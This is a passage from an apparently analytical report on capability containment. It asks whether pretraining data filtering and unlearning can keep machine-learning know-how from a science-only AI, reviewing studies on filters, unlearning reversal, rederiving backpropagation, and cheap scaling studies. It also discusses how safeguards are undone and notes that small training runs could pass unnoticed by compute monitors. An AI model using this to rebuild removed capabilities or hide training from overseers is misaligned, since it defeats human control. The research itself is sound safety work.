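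A good score on labelled examples also doesn't guarantee a good filter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested six ways of recognising text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best was a large language model with written instructions. It had an F1 score of 0.96 but cost too much to run on everything, so they used a smaller model that scored 0.94 and tried adding the large one as a second check. A model trained on data filtered with both did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because their test documents, which a language model had written, differed from real ones.

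The smaller classifier worked better alone. Filtering with it reduced the model's accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%, without a significant drop on the harmless tests. This removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. That is a modest effect for a classifier with such a high score, so a filter can only be judged reliably by training a model on the data it leaves.

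### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, each on the amount of text that Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends. They measured the filter's effect by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's loss on medical papers. At the largest size, the model trained with token filtering had used over 7,000 times that amount, and the model trained with document filtering about 30 times. Both ratios were smaller for smaller models.

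When models are trained on 20 tokens per parameter, computation grows with the square of a model's size. The token-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million (1.8 billion divided by √7,000). With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model has about 330 million parameters. Since 22 million is below the smallest size in the main experiments, the factor of 7,000 probably involves some extrapolation.

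The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults get botulism, one token-filtered model's answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media among the causes. On multiple-choice tests, token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no effect on scores in other sciences.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured the damage to biology knowledge more precisely. They repeated the medical experiment with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters and recorded the loss on the text of the correct answer, which changes even when a small model's choice of answer doesn't. They also tested two additions to document filtering. RMU, an unlearning method, alters a finished model by pushing its internal activity on medical text towards a random pattern. DETER, their own method, follows every 50 ordinary training steps with one step in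 the opposite direction on medical documents that the filter removed, which makes the model worse at predicting them.

The results for the largest model, compared with an unfiltered one, were:

| Method | Added loss, medicine | Added loss, biology | Added loss, other subjects | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 million |
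| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 million |

Both kinds of filtering damaged biology, the subject closest to medicine, about a third as much as medicine itself, and hardly affected other subjects. The damage to biology is larger than "slightly" suggests, and it would have been hidden in an average over all the sciences.

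In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from the training data of a 254-million-parameter model trained on the English Wikipedia. Their weak filter removed only articles classified as biology, about 3.7% of the text. The loss rose slightly on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, even though those articles stayed in the training data. It fell on history, geography and culture, because more of the training went to other subjects. Their strict filter also removed the three neighbouring sciences, which contain a lot of biology. This suppressed biology more strongly but did more damage to the model's performance in those sciences. A developer who removed every paper in which a scientist trains a neural network would be making the same choice, accepting more damage to neighbouring fields in order to suppress machine learning more strongly.

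### Text that the filter misses

Even a careful filter misses some of the forget domain, and models can learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that picked up basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase. When they corrupted their own classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate with a lower threshold and a larger model, but the lower threshold worsened performance in the retain domain. They warn that very large models might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

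Shilov and colleagues developed a method that tolerates missed documents. It reserves a small part of the network for the forget domain, in their Wikipedia model one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as forget-domain changes only the reserved part.
- Text that is clearly retain-domain passes through the network with the reserved part switched off.
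- Text without a confident label can change everything.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. This also removes much of what the model learned from text the classifier missed, because once the reserved parameters have started to specialise, unlabelled text on the forbidden subject tends to change them most.

One test of the method used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to be removed. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. The finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology than either filter for the same loss on other subjects, though it slowed training by about 6%.

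The method would probably preserve a science-only AI's mathematics, but its usefulness is limited because it would also preserve mathematics that machine learning relies on. English and Spanish have mostly different words, so a network can store them in different places, but machine learning papers use the same gradients and matrices as statistics papers. If the statistics papers train the main part of the network to handle gradients, that ability will remain after the developer deletes the reserved part.

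### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that has never read about a subject may still be able to use a text on it. EleutherAI tested this in the *Deep Ignorance* project. Kyle O'Brien led the data filtering, and his later training work triggered Anthropic's classifier.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter first searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 papers on biological threats. More than 91% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. The strict version of the filter removed all the rest. A milder version, used for the last part of training, used a classifier to decide which of the rest to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

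According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier had 98% recall but only 44% precision, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. On one form of the threat test, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of threat-related papers, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood.

EleutherAI then wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the models saw only the question, and in the open-book version they also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version. They lacked the facts but could read and reason about them as well as before.

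Another safeguard, circuit breaking, reduced this ability by training the finished model so that text on the forbidden subject scrambles its internal processing. Combining it with filtering protected against open-book questions, but no combination withstood both these questions and further training.

This weakness matters more for machine learning than for biological threats. Someone could paste a tutorial on transformers into the prompt, and a system that was good at calculus and linear algebra would have all the background needed to follow it. The developer could block outside text, but scientists would want the system to read new papers, including those on networks that predict protein structures. Circuit breaking is not an obvious remedy, because a safeguard that scrambles the processing of text about gradients would also interfere with weather forecasting and seismic inversion.

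### Removing a skill after training

Unlearning would be much cheaper than filtering, because a developer could apply it to an existing model. Two studies from 2025 tested unlearning on a problem close to that of a science-only AI. They removed the ability to write short Python programs and tried to keep school mathematics.

Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal and Release*, had a model generate its own examples of code, trained a small add-on module on them, and subtracted the module from the model's weights. They then added a module trained on school mathematics and repeated the subtraction. The share of programming problems the model solved fell from 69.3% to 0.3%. Its score on mathematics problems also fell, from 74.4% to 65.1%, even though the researchers had used problems of the same kind to protect it. RMU, another unlearning method, left the mathematics intact, but the model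 could still solve 20.6% of the programming problems.

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, got a cleaner separation. For most tasks, performance fell by more than 80% on the target skill and less than 10% on others. But their best method leaves the skill in the model. It checks the network's internal activity and, when the activity looks like programming, replaces the answer with a message that the query is not valid. Someone with the weights could leave out that check. An older method that deletes neurons did poorly in the same comparison. When Li and colleagues used it to remove programming and keep mathematics, the model produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of its neurons, probably because the two skills share some of them. They note that separating highly dependent skills would take a finer analysis.

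Unlearning is also generally easy to undo. In the Wikipedia experiment, reversing RMU took 50 steps of further training, compared with 325 for the weak filter and 350 for the strict one. Some of the ability evidently survives in the weights. Filtering has to begin early for much the same reason. It was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford began it 40% of the way through training.

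The amount of training needed to undo a filter depends heavily on how recovery is measured. Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after 0.10 million tokens, while EleutherAI's models resisted relearning for 305 million. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical papers, which can improve as soon as it learns the vocabulary and style. EleutherAI asked questions that required particular facts. Even DETER's advantage over ordinary filtering is small in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of that model's training tokens.

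### Whether the results carry over to machine learning

The medical experiments removed medicine and kept biology, which medicine depends on. A biologist can know how cells divide without knowing which drug treats an infection or at what dose, and most of what the filter removed was specific medical facts like these. Removing machine learning would be different, because it shares its central equations with the subjects to be kept: statistics, optimization and applied mathematics.

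EleutherAI suspects that filtering can suppress precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text, but not general tendencies such as rudeness. This supports the distinction between training know-how and general tools, because know-how such as the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter fits the description of precise knowledge well and the general tools don't.

A hypothetical collection shows how much depends on the neighbours. Suppose it contains 10 billion tokens of machine learning and 40 billion tokens of statistics and numerical methods. A filter catches 95% of the machine learning and wrongly removes 20% of the rest:

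| | Before filtering | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 10 billion | 9.5 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Statistics and numerical methods | 40 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |

Only 54% of the 17.5 billion tokens removed are about machine learning. The F1 score is 0.69, well within the range of CSET's classifier. A filter with the later classifier's 97% recall and 92% precision would leave only 0.3 billion tokens of machine learning and remove only about 0.8 billion tokens of other text. But that recall and precision come from an index of all the sciences, so they are probably too optimistic here.

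The 8 billion lost tokens, a fifth of the statistics text, would come mostly from the texts that look most like machine learning, such as those on Gaussian processes, automatic differentiation and low-precision matrix iterations. The model might still do well on a general statistics exam, because the filter would remove few explanations of the t-test, but it would know much less about 4D-Var. Training on the remaining text several times could make up for the lost volume, but it would not teach the model a method that only the removed papers described.

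Half a billion tokens is also a lot of machine learning text to leave in the training data. It is roughly 2,500 textbooks of 150,000 words each, and more than EleutherAI used when it tried to retrain the filtered models. The remaining text would be less useful than that comparison suggests if it were mostly passing remarks in papers on other subjects, though a few clear paragraphs could still teach the main ideas.

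Even a perfect filter would leave all 40 billion tokens of statistics and numerical methods, including the adjoint method and the Newton–Schulz iteration. Rathi and Radford note the underlying difficulty that their classifier detects medical knowledge, while they want to remove the text that makes a model better at medicine. Some of that text may not look medical. Machine learning would have many such passages, such as a chapter on optimal control that improves a reader's grasp of backpropagation without mentioning neural networks.

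A developer could try to remove text by its measured influence on machine learning ability instead of by its subject. That would remove the chapter on optimal control and make the system worse at optimal control. DETER raises a similar problem, because training a model to predict machine learning papers badly would also train it to predict derivations and matrix formulas badly. Glarou and Jaggi warn that harmless documents in the suppression set add to the damage, because the model is trained against them. The side effects also depend on technical details. In one of their small models, using the same optimizer averages for ordinary training and suppression added 25.6 to the loss on biology papers, compared with 0.57 when the averages were kept separate.

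One encouraging result from medicine may also not carry over to machine learning. Rathi and Radford found that a token-filtered model could still recognise medical questions, and after a little training it declined them twice as often as an unfiltered model did. A science-only AI that reliably declined machine learning questions would be safer than one that guessed. But Rathi and Radford think the model was mainly distinguishing words it had been trained to predict from words it hadn't. A question about how to minimize a loss over many parameters contains only words that a science-only AI would have been trained to predict thousands of times.

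### An experiment on machine learning itself

None of these experiments removed machine learning from the training data. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out some AI research papers in future, specifically those that explain how a model could cheat, deceive or sabotage. Most papers on optimizers and architectures would stay. Their concern is close to Millidge's.

An experiment that settled the cost test would need at least four models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens:

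1. The first reads the whole collection.
2. The second reads it without the documents that a classifier identifies as machine learning.
3. The third reads it without the individual tokens that a classifier identifies as machine learning.
4. The fourth loses as many tokens as the second, chosen at random from all the technical text.

The fourth model would show how much damage comes merely from training on less technical text. Researchers would repeat the comparison at several filter thresholds, since a single threshold could make the trade-off look better or worse than it is. They would also have to decide what to do with code, because a PyTorch script can teach the same training methods as a paper.

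The choice of science tests would matter as much as the filter. EleutherAI left virology and medical genetics out of its test of harmless biology because they overlapped too much with the questions on threats. That was reasonable for its purpose, but the tests here would have to focus on statistics and optimization, because it is unclear whether those subjects can be separated from machine learning. Suitable tasks would include estimating the rate constants of several simultaneous reactions, deriving the adjoint of a heat-flow model, choosing the penalty for a seismic inversion, and finding out why a matrix iteration fails in half precision.

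The machine learning tests should score named methods, training know-how and general mathematical tools separately. A single average could drop sharply because the model had forgotten what "transformer" means, even if it could still write down the gradient of any network described to it.

The models would have to be fairly large. Rathi and Radford found that models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters were too weak to give useful results on medical exams, and deriving an adjoint is harder than answering a multiple-choice question. Training one model of the size EleutherAI used, on the same amount of text, takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations, enough to require approval under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. A model of that size might fail the science tasks even when trained on unfiltered data, in which case researchers would have to compare losses on scientific text, as Glarou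 and Jaggi did, or train a larger model.

The filter would pass the test if, at some threshold, the second or third model did badly on model-training know-how but matched the first on the science tasks. If a filtered model did worse at science and the fourth model didn't, the damage would come from the particular texts the filter removed, and adding other kinds of text would not repair it.

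## Rebuilding machine learning from what is left

A science-only AI trained on perfectly filtered text would never have read about a neural network, but it would know all the mathematics that goes into one. It might combine that mathematics into a neural network during ordinary scientific work. Suppose a chemist asks it to predict which of K crystal structures a new compound will form. The input x is a list of 100 measured properties, and the chemist has records of several thousand compounds with known structures.

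### Five steps from a chemistry problem to a neural network

The first step is to choose a flexible function, since nobody has a formula for the answer. Scientists often build such functions by adding up simple pieces, such as powers or sine waves. With many inputs this takes too many pieces: a polynomial of degree three in 100 variables has 176,851 terms. One way round the problem is to use fewer pieces and fit their shapes as well. Statisticians introduced a method of this kind in 1981, called projection pursuit regression, in which each piece is a curve applied to a weighted sum of the inputs. If every piece uses the same curve φ, such as the hyperbolic tangent, the function is

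h = φ(W₁x),  z = W₂h

Here h is the list of pieces, z is a list of K scores, and W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices. The formulas omit the constants. This is a neural network with one hidden layer, and repeating the first formula makes it deeper. The system's existing knowledge covers sums of adjustable curves but gives no particular reason to prefer this one to a Gaussian process, which would also be sensible.

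In the second step, the system writes down the likelihood. Boltzmann's formula turns the scores into probabilities, and maximum likelihood gives the loss:

pₖ = exp(zₖ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),  L = −ln p_y

where y is the structure that the compound really formed. Textbooks on physics and statistics contain both formulas.

The third step is to compute the gradient backwards. Let e be a list with a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. Then

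δ₂ = p − e,  ∂L/∂W₂ = δ₂hᵀ

δ₁ = (W₂ᵀδ₂) ∘ φ′(W₁x),  ∂L/∂W₁ = δ₁xᵀ

where φ′ is the slope of φ and ∘ multiplies matching entries. This is the adjoint method again, with δ in place of λ. The system can check the result without a textbook, by changing one weight slightly and seeing whether the loss changes by the predicted amount.

Some practical choices also follow from the equations. If every weight starts at zero, h and δ₁ are both zero, so the gradients are zero and the weights never change. The weights therefore have to start at random values. If the 100 inputs and their weights all have variance 1, the entries of W₁x have a standard deviation of 10, and at 10 the slope of the hyperbolic tangent is below a hundred-millionth. Giving the weights a variance of 1/100 reduces the standard deviation to 1 and keeps most of the slopes large enough for learning. This scaling follows from the variance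 of a sum, although engineers learned a good deal about starting weights by trial.

The fourth step is to move the weights against a noisy gradient, W ← W − aG, where G is the average gradient over a random batch of compounds. The system would get the rule for shrinking the step size a from Robbins and Monro's work on noisy measurements.

The fifth step is to test the fitted function on compounds that were not used to fit it. Scientists do this routinely, and statistics gives the precision of the result. With 1,000 such compounds and an error rate of 10%, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or about 1 percentage point.

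Derivation ends here, because the error rate on new compounds has to be measured. The equations don't determine the best number of layers, number of hidden units, curve φ, step size or batch size. Trying every combination of five values for each takes 3,125 runs. If a small network trains in ten seconds, that is less than nine hours of computing, so the experiments are hardly an obstacle for a problem of this size. The same equations also describe a simple language model if x stands for the preceding words and the K structures become the possible next words, but the experiments then take far more computation.

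### Giving up a conclusion means giving up a premise

A branch of logic deals with what a reasoner must give up in order to stop believing something. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out its standard theory in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). They treat a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. Giving up a sentence, which they call contraction, means moving to a smaller set that no longer entails it. Take these three sentences:

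1. The chain rule gives the gradient of any chain of smooth functions.
2. A layered network is a chain of smooth functions.
3. The chain rule gives the gradient of a layered network.

Deleting only the third sentence doesn't work, because the other two imply it. The reasoner has to give up sentence 1 or sentence 2. Logic doesn't determine which, so the theory adds a selection function that represents what the reasoner most wants to keep. A developer would keep sentence 1, since weather forecasting and seismic inversion depend on it, and delete sentence 2. But sentence 2 is little more than a definition, and a system that writes down h = φ(W₁x) for a chemistry problem has recovered it.

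Training know-how is different because calculus and statistics don't entail it. For example, someone can give up the claim that a language model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and still keep all of calculus.

One objection is that nobody knows everything that follows from what they know. A student who has learned the axioms of arithmetic doesn't know all its theorems, and control theorists had the backward equations for about two decades before they became a famous way to train networks. The theory describes an ideal reasoner with unlimited time. For a real system, entailment shows only that a conclusion can be derived. Whether the system derives it depends on how long the derivation is and whether anything prompts the system to attempt it.

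### Inferring facts that nobody stated

Language models can draw some conclusions that are not stated in their training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the distances between well-known cities and one city identified only by a code number. No single distance identifies the city, but the trained models could say that it was Paris, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. They could also write down a function after training on scattered pairs of its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but both were unreliable when the hidden structure was complicated, and both are now far behind the best models.

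In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning a fact also removes the other facts that imply it. They invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, taught these to four models, and tried to remove single facts. If a model forgets that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child but remembers that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband, anyone can deduce the missing fact. They call removal deep when the target no longer follows from the remaining facts, and minimal when restoring any one of the removed facts would make the target deducible again. Most targets had several minimal sets of facts to remove, and some required removing more than ten facts.

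None of the four unlearning methods removed at least 80% of a minimal set while keeping 80% of the other facts. The losses were concentrated near the target. On the two larger models, one method kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. This resembles the damage to biology when developers filter out medicine. The experiment measured which premises survived, not whether the models would draw the conclusion themselves. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) comes closer to that question by describing how indirect questions can bring back a fact that a model has supposedly unlearned.

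By September 2026 researchers could make the removal more selective. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, used 100 facts about characters in the Harry Potter books for each of two models with around 30 billion parameters. They searched each model for chains of facts that lead to a target, then looked for the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain, counting a fact as more expensive if the model holds it more confidently. With the simplest unlearning method, which trains the model to predict the chosen facts badly, the results were:

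| Facts removed | Chains broken, Qwen3.5 | Reasoning score, Qwen3.5 | Chains broken, Gemma 4 | Reasoning score, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.81 |
| targets only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| targets and all supporting facts found | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| targets and the cheapest set | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The columns for broken chains run from 0, where the model's confidence in the supporting facts is unchanged, to 1, where every chain has a broken link. Removing all the support severely damaged Gemma's reasoning but barely affected Qwen's, so the damage depends heavily on the model. It also depends on the unlearning method, since Gemma still had a reasoning score of 0.71 after a different one. On Qwen, the average score over five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, and machine learning contains many more than 200 facts.

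The least disruptive way to remove backpropagation would probably be to delete the description of a layered network and keep the chain rule, since a model trained on science would assign very high confidence to the chain rule. That would protect the science, but one sentence in a prompt describing such a network would undo the removal.

### Algorithms that models had to reinvent

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed using removal to test whether AI can discover things. Researchers would remove a result, its paraphrases, its supporting lemmas and every chain of reasoning that leads to it, then see whether the model could derive the result again from permitted axioms. Yang ran no experiments. The proposal would run into the problem with the three sentences if applied to backpropagation, because the supporting material includes the adjoint method.

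Zhao, Luo and colleagues tried a version of the experiment on 20 classic computer science algorithms in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026). For each algorithm, they trained models with 4 to 12 billion parameters not to reveal it, then set programming problems that a slower method could not solve within the time limit. Each model had 128 trials per algorithm, could run code, and got comments on failed attempts from a copy of itself.

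Without hints, at least one of the three models recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. One model recovered Dijkstra's method for finding shortest routes in 56% of trials, and another did so in 88%. No model recovered Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer multiplications than the usual procedure. The models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms that a programming site rates as easier and none of the 6 it rates as hardest. When the prompt explained the steps in words, two of the models recovered all 20 at least once.

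These results could overstate or understate the models' ability to rediscover algorithms. The unlearning was incomplete, so the models may have remembered some of the algorithms they appeared to rediscover. Unlearning also damaged the models, which may have caused some of their failures. Gemma's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to 68% on average, and to 46% after it unlearned one of the algorithms it then failed to recover. Damage can't explain every failure, since one of the Qwen models kept its full mathematics score after unlearning Strassen's method and still never recovered it.

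None of the 20 is a machine learning method, but backpropagation seems closer to the recovered group. Strassen's method depends on a combination of sums and products that nothing in the problem suggests. Backpropagation only has to avoid repeated work, and a science-only AI would know from the adjoint method that this is possible, which is a large hint. Zhao and colleagues altered only small models, so larger ones might do better.

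### Programs that search for learning rules

A computer can also find learning methods by trial and error, with very little reasoning. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues started from empty programs and a list of basic mathematical operations, such as adding, multiplying and taking a maximum. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from each example. An evolutionary search repeatedly copied one of the better programs, changed the copy at random and discarded the oldest program.

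The search found two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation, although the chain rule had not been built into it. Programs that happened to update their numbers along the gradient predicted better, so the search kept them. On pairs of classes from the CIFAR-10 photographs, the best evolved program was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer network designed by hand and 77.7% for a linear model. It also included some techniques that engineers use, such as adding noise to the inputs and averaging the weights over time. The search needed an enormous number of trials, because even for a very simple task good programs could be as rare as one in a trillion. Building in the chain rule makes almost all of that search unnecessary.

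*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, went further. Reinforcement learning trains a program through rewards, such as points in a game, and people had designed its update rules by hand. The DeepMind team made the rule a neural network and adjusted it according to how well programs trained with it performed. The resulting rule beat the best human-designed ones on 57 Atari games and did well on games not used in the search. Finding it took 64 hours on 1,024 cores of Google's AI chips. The result shows that computation can replace some human know-how, but because the search started with neural networks, backpropagation and a modern optimizer, it provides little evidence about getting from calculus to the first network.

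In both projects, the people who designed the search already knew what a good answer looked like. They chose problems on which neural networks do well, decided how to score the results, and in AutoML-Zero gave each program a separate part for learning. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that rediscovery in general is evidence of competence but not of creativity, because the answer may be present in the training data or in the design of the test. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, find similar faults in the benchmarks for AI agents that invent learning algorithms. Most of these benchmarks test an algorithm on the same problems the agent used to develop it. Agents that start from a complete program tend only to adjust its settings, while those that start from an empty file sometimes make no progress.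 The algorithms that Goldie and colleagues tested often did worse on hidden data sets than on known ones.

The objection is a good reason not to treat rediscovery as proof of originality. It is weaker when applied to a science-only AI, because scientists would unintentionally supply suitable problems and ways to score the answers. The chemist's question about crystals comes with examples, a right answer for each and an obvious way to count mistakes. So does any request for a fast approximation to a slow simulation.

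### Models that have read only old text

Another way to keep the answer out of the training data is to use only data from before a cut-off date. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Ross Taylor had described a similar experiment with a 1905 cut-off in an interview quoted in Interconnects' *Deep Research, information vs. insight, and the nature of science*. Several people have since built such models.

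The results so far are mostly negative. Zhang Jiaxin's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?", 2026) summarizes a *Nature* report on several of them. Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. One of its answers about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. The model didn't develop the idea, and most of its other answers imitated the language of old physics without explaining anything.

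Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They tested whether the model, which had never read about digital computers, could learn to program from a few Python examples. The only programs it got right were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one success, it turned a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward into one that decodes it, by changing a plus sign to a minus. They also propose testing for later inventions, such as the helicopter and Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines, but report no results.

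Date cut-offs are also hard to enforce. The talkie model contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany, which Levine and colleagues attribute to imperfect filtering. Scanned books can have modern introductions or the wrong date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leakage that uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Models with a cut-off generally predicted later events less well, as they should, but that measure alone can't rule out leakage.

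These failures are weak evidence that a science-only AI would fail too. The models are small by current standards, and the old text is of poor quality. In Levine and colleagues' tests, a model trained on uncorrected machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Relativity also required new physical ideas, while the five steps mostly recombine old ones. Training a model on text from before the early 1980s would be a closer test, since that text would include control theory, modern statistics and computers. But the perceptron had been in print for over 20 years by then, so researchers would still have to filter the text by subject.

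### Textbook methods need only reasoning

The best current systems can already do much harder derivations than the one for the crystal problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics with checkable answers, and concluded that the best agents can accurately carry out the concrete calculations that such research requires. Taking away web search and the background papers made little difference, which Chandra and colleagues interpret as a sign that the agents had memorized much of the literature. Relying on memorized literature wouldn't handicap a science-only AI here, because the developer keeps the literature it needs for backpropagation.

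Results on a stricter test are less impressive. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on deriving published results and on working out the consequences of changing a theory's assumptions. The best model completely solved 68% of the published derivations, and the best score on the changed theories was 74% without tools. The models still made conceptual errors and left gaps in their arguments. But deriving the gradient of a layered network is an undergraduate exercise, and the system can check the result numerically.

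The textbook methods therefore fail the recovery test. A capable science-only AI with a reason to derive them could do so from what it already knows, so filtering them out would do little more than delay it.

It is harder to say whether the system would have a reason to look. Chandra and colleagues discuss why agents that solve such problems so well have not yet led breakthroughs in theoretical physics. According to Zhang Jiaxin's article, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models can't leap from a puzzling observation to an explanation nobody had proposed, as Einstein did. As a partial counterexample, the article reports that an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT called the result real conceptual progress, though it combined ideas already in the literature. The five steps require only that kind of recombination. A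 user could also give the system a reason to look just by asking for a program that learns to predict the next word.

### What a small scaling study would take

Training know-how needs experiments, so recovering it takes computation and data as well as a reason to look. The ratio of tokens to parameters is a convenient example. Suppose a science-only AI has somehow arrived at a transformer and wants to know how to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more text. It could train seven sizes of model at each of five budgets: 10¹⁷, 3 × 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸, 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ operations. The 35 runs would take

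7 × (0.1 + 0.3 + 1 + 3 + 10) × 10¹⁸ ≈ 10²⁰ operations

At the largest budget, the best model should have roughly 290 million parameters and be trained on 5.8 billion tokens of text. If one modern graphics processor manages 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the whole study would take about 93 hours and, at $3 an hour, cost less than $300. This is probably the right order of magnitude. In *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, Constantin (2026) describes a hobby project that trained a model with 340 million parameters on text from before 1900 and cost about $80 in total.

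An AI new to the subject would make mistakes, as Kaplan's team at OpenAI did. But even repeating the study 30 times would cost under $10,000 and take 3 × 10²¹ operations, less than a third of the amount at which the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would start to require approval for a single run. The AI could use scientific papers as its text, although the ratio it found might differ from the one for web pages.

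The small study has limits, however carefully it is done. Mlodozeniec and Frei's results suggest that its curves would be very uncertain by 3 × 10²¹ operations, 300 times its largest run. Training Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 630,000 times that run. The AI would also have had to think of the transformer, and small experiments would show only part of the transformer's advantage.

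Finding out what works at that scale requires training at roughly that scale. At the same speed and price as before, a single run the size of Llama 3 70B's would take 5.8 million processor-hours and cost about $17.5 million. Someone monitoring a university's computers might easily mistake the small study for a week of molecular simulations, but would almost certainly notice the large run.
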